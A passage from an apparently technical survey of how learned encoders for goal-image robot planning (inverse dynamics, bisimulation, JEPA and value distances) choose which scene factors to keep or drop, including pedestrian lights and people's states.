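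To state what AC-State recovers, they split the world into a *control-endogenous* state $s$, which the actions affect, and an exogenous part $e$, which evolves on its own. Among the encoders with the lowest loss they take the one with the fewest distinct outputs, and they claim that it gives two images the same output exactly when $s$ is the same. The proof has two halves. Knowing $e$ never improves the guess about the action, so the smallest encoder drops it. Any two different values of $s$ can be told apart by the first action needed to reach them from some common starting point, so merging them would cost something. The proof assumes that:

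- each image determines both $s$ and $e$;
- $s$ has finitely many values and changes deterministically;
- the agent can get from any value of $s$ to any other within $D$ steps;
- the recorded behaviour ignores $e$ and tries everything.

The third condition excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot that gets stuck for good or, in a kitchen, a broken cup.

On a real robot arm surrounded by a television, flashing lights and bobbing toys, AC-State recovered the arm's nine positions from 14,000 images. A decoder trained on its embeddings reconstructed the television and lights as blank. A one-step inverse model merged three of the nine positions, as expected from the theory. In a simulation of nine identical mazes, each with its own agent, the encoder trained on one agent's actions captured that agent's position and ignored the other eight. Image edits or pixel error could not have identified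 the right maze, because only the actions in the data distinguish that agent from the others.

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that $K = D$ is too short for the guarantee to hold, using a four-state example in which $D$ is 3 but two of the states can be distinguished only after four steps. A limit of $2D^2 + D$, or 21 steps for $D = 3$, is enough in general. But if the agent can visit each state only at regular intervals, there may be no sufficient limit, because the classifier is given $k$ and so never has to separate two states that cannot both be reached from one start in the same number of steps. Levine, Stone and Zhang prove that adding a forward prediction loss on the embeddings, along with the longer limit, restores the guarantee.

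Inverse dynamics can also replace the goal distance without changing the encoder. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) froze LeWorldModel and trained a small network to predict the next action from the current embedding, the goal embedding and the number of steps left. Over 200 trials per task, the network succeeded in 98.7% of cube-moving attempts, compared with 67.0% for the usual search, and in 84.2% of block-pushing attempts, compared with 82.5%. Each decision took less than a hundredth of the time. Because the network learns to use the parts of the goal embedding that help it predict actions, it might learn to ignore a lamp that never affects them, but it cannot recover a factor that the encoder has lost.

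### Splitting the embedding into parts

The methods so far throw the unwanted factors away. World models that divide their latent into parts keep them, in a separate place. *Task Informed Abstractions*, the method of *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), trains a task part $s^+$ and a distractor part $s^-$ side by side. In outline, its loss is

$$-\ln p(o_t\,|\,s^+_t,s^-_t)-\ln p(r_t\,|\,s^+_t)+\lambda\,\max_q \ln q(r_t\,|\,s^-_t),$$

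plus terms for predicting how each part evolves. The two parts together must redraw the image, and the task part must predict the reward. In the last term an adversary $q$ tries to read the reward from the distractor part, and the loss penalises its success.

*Denoised MDPs*, a 2022 method from Tongzhou Wang and colleagues, sorts information by whether the agent controls it as well as whether it affects reward. One part of the model's state holds factors that the agent controls and that affect reward, a second holds factors that affect reward but that the agent can't control, and a third holds whatever has no effect on reward. Training penalizes information in the first part more heavily than in the others, so the first part holds only what the others can't. The agent needs only the first part to choose actions, because the second adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does.

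The differences show up in a kitchen where the robot earns a reward for a shelved cup, minus the household's current electricity price:

| Scene factor | Bisimulation | Inverse dynamics | Task Informed Abstractions, task part | Denoised MDPs, controllable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Lamp the robot can switch | dropped | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Price on a wall display | kept | dropped | kept | dropped |
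| Tree outside the window | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

Lamb and colleagues object that such models must fully learn the distractors before setting them aside, and that Task Informed Abstractions may struggle when the distractors are hard to model. But a goal-image planner could benefit from having learned them, because it could leave the distractor part out of the goal distance for most tasks and include it when a user photographs the kitchen to show how the lamp should be.

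### Distances measured in steps

A last family gives up on sorting factors and defines the distance to a goal as the time needed to get there. Suppose every step away from the goal costs 1 and later costs count for less by a factor $\gamma$. A state $n$ steps from the goal then has a total cost of

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 1 at one step, about 8 at ten steps and 18.5 at fifty, and it never exceeds 20. Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced VIP in 2022. It learns an embedding from videos of people, without any record of actions, and the distance to a goal frame in that embedding plays this role.

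Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, bring the idea to JEPA planning. They set $V(s,g) = -\lVert f(s)-f(g)\rVert_2$ and, for each recorded step and each goal, compute the error

$$\delta=-\mathbf 1[s_t\neq g]+\gamma V(s_{t+1},g)-V(s_t,g).$$

The loss is $\delta^2$ with a larger weight when $\delta$ is positive, so the encoder learns more from the quickest routes in the data than from average ones. Then they train a predictor on the frozen encoder and plan as usual. One variant replaces the ordinary distance with a *quasi-distance*, which may differ between the way there and the way back.

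| How the encoder learns | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive frames close, random pairs far apart | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Prediction, with a term against collapse | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Value distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value quasi-distance | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The figures are success rates over 200 wall trials and 80 maze trials. The quasi-distance clearly helps on the wall tasks with small steps, but its lead over prediction in the maze could be due to chance. Training one encoder on both the value and prediction losses did worse than training on the value loss alone. The images show little besides an agent and some walls, so the experiment tests whether the distance decreases towards the goal and hardly tests what the encoder ignores.

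The value-distance loss weights each factor by how long it takes to put right, so a lamp across the room may count more than a cup within reach. A factor that the robot can never change counts most of all. Destrade and colleagues draw some goals at random from other recordings, and if those have different wallpaper, no route reaches them, so the correct distance is the maximum (20, with the discount above). Inverse dynamics would ignore the wallpaper, while a value distance makes matching it an overriding demand. If the tablecloth has changed since the photograph was taken, every plan may end up nearly 20 away, and the planner can't tell which is better. A cup can be broken in one step but never mended, which is a good reason to prefer the quasi-distance, although Destrade and colleagues found that it helped even where the way there and the way back take equally long.

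### What the agent never moved

The criticism that inverse dynamics drops everything the agent cannot move has less force for a strictly exogenous factor such as the weather, which affects every plan about equally. Lamb and colleagues define exogenous factors as aspects of the world that can never interact with the agent, and they intend their control-endogenous state to include an obstacle that blocks the arm.

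The encoder learns from what the agent moved in the recordings, which may not include everything it could move. Suppose the recordings show a robot arm moving cups without ever touching the vase at the end of the counter. The vase never helps to predict an action, so the smallest encoder leaves it out. A planner that later sweeps an arm across the counter incurs no penalty for smashing the vase, even though the goal photograph shows it intact. The formal condition that the data must cover every controllable state excludes this case, but people who collect robot data have good reasons to keep the robot from breaking things, so their data may not meet the condition.

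Some uncontrollable factors also matter because they determine which action is right. Ayan Pendharkar's 2026 experiment used such a visual cue. Random actions don't depend on the cue, so training an inverse model on them doesn't favour keeping it. If the data came from a skilled operator who reacted to the cue, it would help predict the first action whenever the later image left that action in doubt, and the encoder might keep it. The invariances therefore depend on whose actions are in the data, which few people who photograph a goal will know.

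### When the goal picture comes after the reward

Reward-based methods have a different weakness. The reward is fixed during training, before the goal image is given. Zhang and colleagues prove that a DBC embedding carries over to a new reward if the new reward depends only on factors that influenced the old one. They froze an encoder trained for walking and successfully used it to train agents to stand and to run. They say it would not carry over to picking up objects, because the objects don't affect a reward for walking.

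In the kitchen, an encoder trained on the cup reward gives the same embedding whether the lamp is on or off. If the goal image shows the cup shelved and the lamp on, and the robot starts with the cup shelved and the lamp off, the goal distance is 0 and the planner leaves the lamp off. A goal image can only select among outcomes that the training reward distinguished, which removes much of the reason for giving goals as images.

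Defenders can reply by removing the reward or by adding more rewards. *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) keeps only the part of the bisimulation metric that compares futures. A distance of 0 between all states satisfies that part on its own, so another term has to keep states apart, and that term will influence which differences the encoder preserves. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases its distance on controllability, which also avoids having to choose the gap $k$ of a multi-step inverse model. Its representation again includes the lamp, along with everything else the robot can move in its data.

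Training on several rewards gives the designer finer control. If one reward is for a shelved cup and another is for a lit lamp, the same calculation as before puts each state at a distance of 1 from its opposite. The photographer who wanted the lamp on now gets it. But the one who only wanted the cup put away has the invented kitchen's original problem again, because the planner may leave the cup on the counter to avoid switching off the lamp.

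With each reward added to the family, the goal image imposes some constraints it previously missed, and some of these may be unwanted. In the extreme case, the family contains every reward defined on the hidden state. Kim restates the standard result that a latent recording the agent's exact beliefs about that state is sufficient for computing the best behaviour under any of these rewards. Such a latent ignores nothing that the agent could know about the scene, so a distance computed over all of it would penalise differences in the lamp, the bowl and the tablecloth alike.

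## The argument that no learned representation is neutral

Sceptics argue that no distance between images is a neutral starting point to which a user's preferences could be added later. To penalise differences in the lamp, the bowl and the tablecloth equally, one must first decide what the separate differences are and what units to measure them in, and the images alone don't determine either choice.

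### Why some properties must count for more

The oldest version of the argument is the *ugly duckling theorem*, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. If every property counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two, so a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

A property here is any way of dividing the scenes into those that have it and those that lack it, so four scenes allow 2⁴ = 16 properties. For any two different scenes $x$ and $y$, each property can be paired with the one that differs from it only in whether $x$ has it. In each pair, $x$ and $y$ agree on exactly one property, meaning that both have it or both lack it. Any two scenes therefore agree on 8 of the 16 properties.

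Most of the 16 properties sound contrived, but a single contrived one is enough to cause trouble:

| Scene | Cup on shelf | Lamp on | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal photograph | yes | yes | no |
| Only the lamp is wrong | yes | no | yes |
| Only the cup is wrong | no | yes | yes |
| Both are wrong | no | no | no |

The scene with both things wrong is the furthest from the goal if we compare only the first two columns. If we compare all three, every other scene differs from the goal in two places. If we compare only the last two, the scene with both things wrong differs in one place and the scene with only the lamp wrong differs in two, so a planner would rank leaving both wrong above leaving only the lamp wrong. Yet the last two columns identify each scene as completely as the first two do. We can't dismiss the third property as artificial, because someone who started from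 the last two columns would have to define "cup on shelf" as a combination of them.

The usual reply to the theorem is that some similarities matter more to living things. An animal that weighs stripes and teeth heavily will avoid tigers. This is a good reason to trust human judgements of similarity, but it doesn't make them neutral, because the weights come from the need to survive.

The theorem establishes little about encoders. No network weighs all conceivable properties equally, so every encoder already has some bias. The theorem does not settle whether the architecture and the data can produce an acceptable bias without anybody stating what they want.

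### What unlabelled pictures leave undecided

A *disentangled* encoder would give each scene factor its own number in the embedding. A planner could then ignore the lamp by leaving the lamp's number out of the goal distance. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled pictures cannot guarantee disentanglement.

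Suppose the cup's position $z_1$ and the room's brightness $z_2$ vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a rendering function $r$ turns them into a picture. Now define two mixed factors:

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Each mixed factor has mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2=1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the mixed pair has the same distribution as the original pair. A second rendering function that undoes the rotation and then applies $r$ produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. No method can determine from the pictures alone which world produced them, and an encoder that separates the factors of one world mixes those of the other. Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees also works,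 so there are infinitely many such worlds.

The theorem covers two or more factors and any distribution that has a density and in which the factors are independent. The proof converts each factor to a Gaussian one, applies a rotation (or reflection) whose matrix has no zero entries, and converts back.

In the Gaussian case, the mixing doesn't change an ordinary goal distance, because a rotation preserves all distances. It matters only if someone wants to drop or reweight a factor. With other distributions, the distance changes too. Suppose both factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and the goal is at (0.5, 0.5). A plan that ends at (0.9, 0.5) misses by 0.40, and one that ends at (0.8, 0.8) misses by 0.42. After the factors are converted to Gaussians, rotated by 45 degrees and converted back, the first plan misses by 0.45 and the second by 0.38. The planner therefore switches from the first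 plan to the second, although the pictures have the same distribution as before.

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing methods separate the factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures, such as drawn shapes and toy cars, whose factors were known. The models were six variants of the *variational autoencoder*, an autoencoder that adds noise to its embedding and pushes the embedding towards independent Gaussian numbers. They trained each variant at six strengths of its extra penalty, with 50 random seeds at each strength, and used six scores to measure how well the models separated the factors. On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in a score. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed.

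With labels, one could tell which runs had gone well, but signals available without labels, such as reconstruction error, were not reliable guides. Reusing the best settings from one labelled data set on another matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the score also changed.

The models are small and the pictures simple, so the experiment is better evidence about those six methods than about encoders trained on millions of photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a longer follow-up with more than 14,000 models, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) added that a representation can count as separated by one score but not by another.

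The theorem is also easy to overstate. The mixing is invertible, so it preserves all the information, and a flexible enough probe could still recover the cup. The theorem assumes single pictures with no record of time, actions or which pictures belong together. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. They recommend that researchers state their assumptions and study settings where the learner interacts with the world, sees grouped examples or sees events in order.

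### Rescaling an embedding without changing its loss

Mixing the factors is harmless to the goal distance when it amounts to a rotation, but stretching them is not, and training by prediction permits both. Suppose a JEPA has reached zero prediction error, so that $p(f(o_t)) = f(o_{t+1})$ for every pair of frames. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and replace the two networks with

$$f_A(o)=A\,f(o),\qquad p_A(z)=A\,p(A^{-1}z).$$

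Then $p_A(f_A(o_t)) = A\,p(f(o_t)) = A\,f(o_{t+1}) = f_A(o_{t+1})$, and the error is still zero. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a predictor without actions. The same proof holds when $p$ takes the action as a second input.

Suppose one plan misses the goal embedding by (1, 0) and another by (0, 2). The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the planner picks the first plan. If a matrix $A$ divides the second axis of the embedding by four, the misses become (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), with squared distances of 1 and 0.25, so the planner picks the second plan. The world models with and without $A$ both predict perfectly and contain the same information. Since $\lVert A\delta\rVert^2=\delta^\top A^\top A\,\delta$ for a miss $\delta$, a suitable $A$ can produce any positive weighting of the axes.

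Real models don't reach zero error. A general $A$ multiplies their prediction loss by a factor between the squares of its smallest and largest stretches. Dividing one axis by four therefore never raises the loss and can cut it to as little as a sixteenth. Because shrinking can lower the loss, whatever prevents a JEPA from collapsing also helps to set the weights in the goal distance, although its designer added it for another reason.

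Training ends up at a particular scale even where the loss allows many, as in the deep linear networks of Littwin and colleagues, but that scale is hardly neutral because it depends on the number of layers. In a five-layer encoder, the features with predictabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 differed by a factof of about 350 in their contributions to the goal distance. In a two-layer encoder, they would differ by a factor of only about 10. People don't choose the number of layers according to how much a lamp should affect the goal distance.

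*Social-JEPA* also measures how far separately trained encoders differ. Two encoders learned from photographs of toys taken from directions 160 degrees apart, and a single matrix fitted afterwards predicted one embedding from the other with an $R^2$ of 0.891 (1 would be perfect). That matrix stretched some directions 1.68 times as much as others. Squared, this is a factor of 2.8, so the encoders could rank two plans in opposite orders if the plans' costs differ by less than that factor. Zhang and colleagues had standardised every coordinate first, which removes some of the difference in scale. The measurements need some caution, because the preprint gives the $R^2$ for ImageNet as 0.873 in one table and 0.489 in another.

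### Forcing the embedding to be Gaussian

The most direct way to remove the freedom to stretch an embedding is to fix its distribution. LeWorldModel's regulariser, SIGReg, tests whether the embeddings match a standard bell curve along one direction at a time. Maes and colleagues cite a theorem that matching this curve in every direction makes the whole distribution a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

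If $z$ has this distribution, then $Az$ has covariance $AA^\top$, and it keeps the distribution only if $AA^\top=I$. So $A$ must be a rotation or a reflection, both of which preserve distances. This rules out the matrix that divided an axis by four.

This answers the rescaling argument, but as in the linear joint-embedding solution of Van Assel and colleagues, the distance then measures each change roughly in units of how much that factor usually varied in the training data. Suppose that in one set of recordings the cup's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the lamp's brightness one of 20 points. A cup 10 cm out of place adds 1 to the squared distance, and a lamp 40 points too dim adds 4. In recordings from another kitchen, people move the cup less and the dimmer more, so the standard deviations are 5 cm and 40 points. The same cup error now adds 4 and the same lamp error adds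 1, so which error counts more depends on what people happened to move in the training recordings.

Removing correlations has an odder effect, because it heavily penalizes departures from the usual pattern. Suppose the lamp tended to be brighter when the cup stood further along the counter, with a correlation of 0.9. If the cup is one standard deviation out of place and the lamp is right, the penalty is $1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.3$. If both are off by one standard deviation in the same direction, the penalty is only $2/(1+0.9)\approx1.05$. A planner would therefore choose to get both wrong rather than only the cup.

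These weights have some justification. People often keep something constant because they want it that way, such as a stove that is always off when nobody is cooking, and a distance that heavily penalises rare changes would protect that state. But it would also penalise turning the page of a calendar, which someone does once a month. If a factor never varied in the recordings, its spread is zero and the rule gives it no weight, because nothing in training determined how the encoder responds to it.

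Fixing the distribution also doesn't rule out nonlinear maps. For example, a map can rotate each point around the origin by an angle of $\pi\lVert z\rVert^2$. Two-dimensional Gaussian data keep exactly the same distribution, because each point stays at the same distance from the centre. But the point (1, 0) makes a half turn to (−1, 0), while (1.41, 0) makes a full turn and returns to where it started, so the distance between them grows from 0.41 to 2.41.

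### When prediction recovers the true factors

In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that such curved maps lose under certain conditions. Results of this kind are called *identifiability* theorems, because they state when the data identify the hidden factors. Their world has $n$ independent factors $z$, each Gaussian with variance 1, and in the next frame the factors are

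$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. An unknown function turns the factors into pictures. Let $h$ be the combined map from true factors to embedding. LeJEPA, the method they analyse, pulls the embeddings of successive frames together while keeping the embedding Gaussian:

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal N(0,I_n).$$

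Because the embedding has a fixed variance, minimising this distance is the same as maximising the correlation between successive embeddings. Any output $h_i$ splits into a straight-line part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose shares of the variance $w_1, w_2, w_3,\dots$ add up to 1. In a Gaussian world, the part of degree $d$ keeps a correlation of only $\rho^d$ from one frame to the next, so

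$$\mathbb{E}[h_i(z')h_i(z)]=w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho .$$

With $\rho=0.9$, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. The best encoder is therefore linear in the true factors, and the Gaussian constraint makes it a rotation or reflection, $h(z)=Qz$.

They also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent factors, unchanging distributions and additive noise, only the Gaussian one guarantees a linear result. The recovery error stays small when the encoder falls slightly short of the minimum loss. If its loss exceeds the minimum by $\delta$ and the embedding has exactly the required covariance, the average squared recovery error is at most $D+D^2$, where $D=\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.018$, this bound is 0.11, summed over all the factors.

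The experiments agree with the theorem where its conditions hold. On synthetic data with up to 1,024 factors, a linear map from the embedding recovered the factors with an $R^2$ above 0.999. A harder test used images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, $R^2$ reached 0.95, and straight lines in the embedding gave paths about as short as the best possible ones. When the pairs of frames came from 10,000 episodes of an agent performing its task, a linear map from the true angles to the embedding never reached an $R^2$ above 0.50, and the paths were longer. Those recordings break several of the theorem's conditions at once, since the angles are not Gaussian and the two joints change at different rates.

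Recordings from a household would break the conditions at least as badly. A lamp that is either on or off does not follow a bell curve, and brightness and cup position are rarely independent. The theorem also requires the embedding to have as many numbers as the world has factors, while LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers for scenes with a handful of factors. Klindt and colleagues list both that mismatch and actions as open problems.

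The argument against curved maps relies on the noise $\eta$, which makes a curved feature harder to forecast than a straight one. Giving the predictor the action can remove this difficulty. If the current state and the action determine the next state exactly, as in many simulators, a flexible enough predictor can be exact in any invertible encoding, including the one that turns points around the origin. Only the network's architecture and training could then favour a straight encoding.

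Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the recovered embedding gives the same best actions as planning in the true factors, provided the cost function doesn't change under rotation. Distance to a goal photograph in effect meets this condition, because the photograph passes through the same encoder and rotates with everything else. But the true factors here have a variance of 1, so this distance weights one standard deviation of every factor equally. Someone who cares about the cup and not the lamp needs a cost function that singles out one direction, which the theorem doesn't cover.

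### What other assumptions fix

Several kinds of extra information can take the place of the Gaussian world. Klindt and colleagues list results that rely on changes over time, on image edits, on interventions and on labels, among others. For a goal distance, it matters whether an assumption fixes only which factors the embedding keeps or also how far apart it places them:

| Added information | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
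|---|---|---|
| Edits that never change content (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | which factors the embedding keeps | any re-encoding of them that stays evenly spread |
| Actions over several steps (Lamb and colleagues) | which pictures show the same controllable state | every distance between different states |
| Gaussian steps and a Gaussian embedding (Klindt and colleagues) | the factors, each in units of its spread | rotations, which don't affect distance |
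| A reward (the bisimulation metric) | the distances themselves | nothing, for that one reward |

The entry for actions follows from the loss. AC-State trains a classifier to predict an action from two embeddings. If the encoder relabeled its outputs, a flexible classifier could learn the new labels and predict actions just as well. The recovered state is exact under the method's assumptions, but the difference between two states' embeddings need not mean anything. Rewards do fix the scale, because bisimulation training pulls distances in the embedding towards differences in reward, and the reward's designer chose its units.

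Paired pictures and labels can supply weights later, once the embedding is linear in the factors. Two photographs that differ only in the lamp then give the lamp's direction $u$, scaled to length 1, since the lamp moves every scene's embedding the same way. The planner can remove that direction from any miss $\delta$ by using

$$C=\lVert\delta\rVert^2-(u\cdot\delta)^2 .$$

If the cost ignores the second axis, which represents the lamp, the plans that missed by (1, 0) and (0, 2) have costs of 1 and 0, and dividing that axis by four doesn't change them. Similarly, if a factor is an exact linear function of a 192-number embedding, 193 labelled pictures in general position are enough to find that function.

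Both methods need the lamp to move the embedding in the same direction in every scene. Exact linear recovery guarantees this, but with an ordinary encoder the direction may depend on whether the counter is empty or crowded. More pairs can then only give an average direction, and the lamp still contributes to the cost.

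## Important features the agent can neither predict nor control, including the states of people

A planner can remove the lamp's direction from a goal distance because the embedding contains that direction. No planner can recover a scene factor that the encoder dropped, so missing constraints are harder to fix than unwanted ones. Training by prediction tends to drop what the model can't predict, and training by inverse dynamics drops what the agent doesn't move. These omissions are harmless if every important factor is predictable or controllable. But a delivery robot at a crossing can neither predict nor change the pedestrian light, which determines whether the robot should go.

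### A coin flip that decides the reward

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) studies this problem in a simple case where the important feature is a single bit. The images are 12 × 12 greyscale, and a 3 × 3 patch in one corner takes one of two values. A wave pattern that moves in a fixed way fills the background, so a model can learn to predict everything except the patch.

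Pendharkar varied two properties of the bit independently. The bit is *controllable* if the agent's action changes its next value. It is *relevant* if it determines the reward, with the agent earning 1 whenever its action matches the bit. The pedestrian light corresponds to an uncontrollable, relevant bit.

An uncontrollable bit keeps its value from one frame to the next with probability $p$, which Pendharkar could set anywhere from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 (no change). Changing $p$ changes how predictable the bit is without changing its relevance, so an encoder that loses the bit at $p = 0.5$ can't have lost it because it was irrelevant. The main experiments use $p = 0.5$.

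Pendharkar trained one encoder design with six objectives: reconstruction, a plain JEPA, a JEPA whose predictor also receives the action, a JEPA with an extra term for controllable features, a JEPA with inverse dynamics, and a JEPA with reward labels. Each encoder trained for 4,000 steps on 20,000 recorded transitions, with three random seeds per objective. Pendharkar then tested whether a linear probe could recover the bit from the frozen 128-number embedding. Guessing scores 0.50, and the bit counted as kept if the probe scored at least 0.75.

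| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with a controllability term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with inverse dynamics, skilled agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
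| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The reward labels led the encoder to keep exactly the two relevant bits. Reconstruction also kept them, but only because it kept everything.

In the recordings behind the inverse-dynamics row, the agent mostly took the rewarded action, so its actions revealed the uncontrollable, relevant bit. With random actions, the score for that bit was 0.52. This confirms the earlier suspicion that an inverse model's invariances depend on whose actions are in the data. If skilled operators steer around people, an inverse model trained on their recordings can better predict the operators' actions by encoding where the people are.

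Pendharkar ruled out collapse by estimating how many independent directions the embeddings used. The encoders that lost the bit still used about 40, so they had kept plenty of information about the background. A second test on a small grid world gave the same ordering, although the JEPA with actions reached 0.61 and the JEPA with inverse dynamics reached 0.60, with large differences between seeds. Pendharkar attributes these scores to a few runs in which the random actions happened to carry some information about the bit.

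### Why reward labels rescue the bit

A simplified calculation explains the result. Suppose the embedding stores the bit as $+w$ or $-w$ in one coordinate. If the next bit is a coin flip, the best forecast for that coordinate is 0, and the squared error is $w^2$. Shrinking $w$ lowers the prediction loss, which is smallest at $w = 0$, when the embedding no longer stores the bit.

If the model must also predict the reward, its best guess without the bit is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. With the bit and the action, the error is 0, so training now favors keeping $w$ above zero. Reward prediction adds little pressure to make $w$ large, because a flexible reward predictor can use a weak signal as well as a strong one. The term against collapse does favor a larger $w$, but a probe accuracy of 1.00 doesn't show how much the bit would count in a goal distance.

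Pendharkar's comparison of distances has the same limitation. According to the bisimulation metric, two scenes that differ in the bit should be 1 apart. In a single run, the average embeddings for the bit's two values were about 2 apart under reconstruction and 0.105 apart under JEPA. But Pendharkar rescaled every direction by its spread before measuring these distances, which makes a faint bit look strong.

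Enlarging JEPA's embedding from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. This fits the calculation, since extra coordinates don't make the coin flip easier to predict. Reward labels helped even when they were scarce. Labeling 2% of the transitions, about 400, raised accuracy to 0.77, just past the threshold, though the probe was still wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Labeling 5% gave perfect accuracy.

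### How far the result reaches

The table's result for the controllable bit doesn't fit the explanation. This bit toggles with the agent's action, so the current bit and the action together determine the next one. The JEPA with actions could have predicted it perfectly, yet its probe scored 0.51. Pendharkar describes the controllable, relevant bit as the trivial case that every objective keeps, but the scores contradict this. Perhaps the toggling is the cause, because neither the bit nor the action alone predicts the next bit, and a network may need a long time to learn that the two together do.

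Scores near 0.5 therefore aren't enough to show that the encoder lost the bit because the bit was unpredictable. Varying $p$ gives better evidence. In a third environment, with 32 × 32 images, JEPA's accuracy was 1.00 at $p = 1$ but 0.61 at $p = 0.5$, where it varied a good deal between seeds. Reconstruction scored 1.00 throughout.

This single-author preprint uses tiny synthetic images, and Pendharkar says it doesn't show that V-JEPA or any other pretrained model fails on a real task. The success of reconstruction is also weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The embedding had 128 numbers for a 144-pixel picture, and the patch covered a sixteenth of the picture, so the encoder hardly had to choose what to keep.

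The main reply comes from predictive closure, Levy and colleagues' account of which features a JEPA keeps as a set. Nothing else in Pendharkar's images depended on the bit except the reward, which the camera doesn't show. When something visible did depend on an equally random traffic light, probes read the light more accurately. The two results agree, and together they narrow the danger to unpredictable features whose importance never shows in the video, such as a warning lamp over a laboratory door when all the footage shows an empty corridor.

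A coin flip at every frame is also an extreme case. At four frames a second, an indicator that changes about once a minute keeps its state from one frame to the next with probability 0.996. Pendharkar varies this probability, and for most things that matter in a kitchen it is much closer to 0.996 than to 0.5.

### Which states of a person are hard to predict

Training recordings seldom show the robot affecting a person, as with the vase at the end of the counter. A method that learns from these recordings would therefore treat a person's state as uncontrollable, although a real robot can knock someone over or frighten them. Leaving the weather out of the goal distance does little harm because no plan can change it, but if a plan can injure someone, leaving out that person's state removes the only part of the cost that would penalize the plan.

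Some states of a person are much more predictable than others. Someone who is standing now will almost certainly be standing a quarter of a second later, and distress can last for minutes. Training an encoder to predict should favour keeping both, just as it favours keeping wallpaper. Gaze jumps several times a second, so it is almost as unpredictable as a coin flip, and a wince is somewhere in between.

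Gaze could still survive if it helps to predict what happens next, as when someone looks at a cup before reaching for it. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) tested a related question, whether a video model uses one person to predict another. They continued training V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, on video of people. They then hid one person in clips of two people and compared the model's error in predicting the hidden person's embedding with and without the partner in view. Across nine designs trained to model people and their interactions, removing the partner raised the error by at most 0.72% on ordinary clips. On scripted clips in which two people act together, the increase was 2.02% for the best model trained on ordinary video.

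So recording one person's state helps a video model very little in predicting another person's behaviour. But the measure averages over the hidden person's whole body, so it would barely change if a glance altered only the path of a hand. The clips also last only a few seconds, so none could show both a person's distress and a neighbour arriving five minutes later.

### Faces smaller than a patch

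A face may also be too small in the image for the encoder to register its state. Suppose a person 1.7 m tall fills half the height of a 256 × 256 image, which V-JEPA 2 divides into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each centimetre covers about three quarters of a pixel. The body spans eight patches from head to foot, but the face is roughly 14 pixels by 11, smaller than one of the image's 256 patches. The iris is about one pixel wide, and a sideways glance moves it by less than half a pixel.

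At this distance the camera image doesn't show a person's gaze, so no training rule can recover it. A facial expression may leave faint traces in a dozen or so pixels. Reconstruction, the safest method for Pendharkar's bit, devotes almost no capacity to these traces because it allocates capacity by pixel error. Posture affects much more of the image, since a fall changes every patch the body occupied and every patch where it lands.

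A close-up photo of the person would improve the goal image, but the planner compares that image with the view from the robot's camera, so the camera would also have to be close to the person.

### Blurred faces in the training images

Some encoders learned from pictures with blurred faces. Oquab and colleagues collected 1.2 billion web images for DINOv2 and blurred the identifiable faces. They trained the encoder on smaller, curated collections such as ImageNet-22k and on the web images most similar to those in the collections. They mention blurring only for the web images, so DINOv2 probably saw some sharp faces as well.

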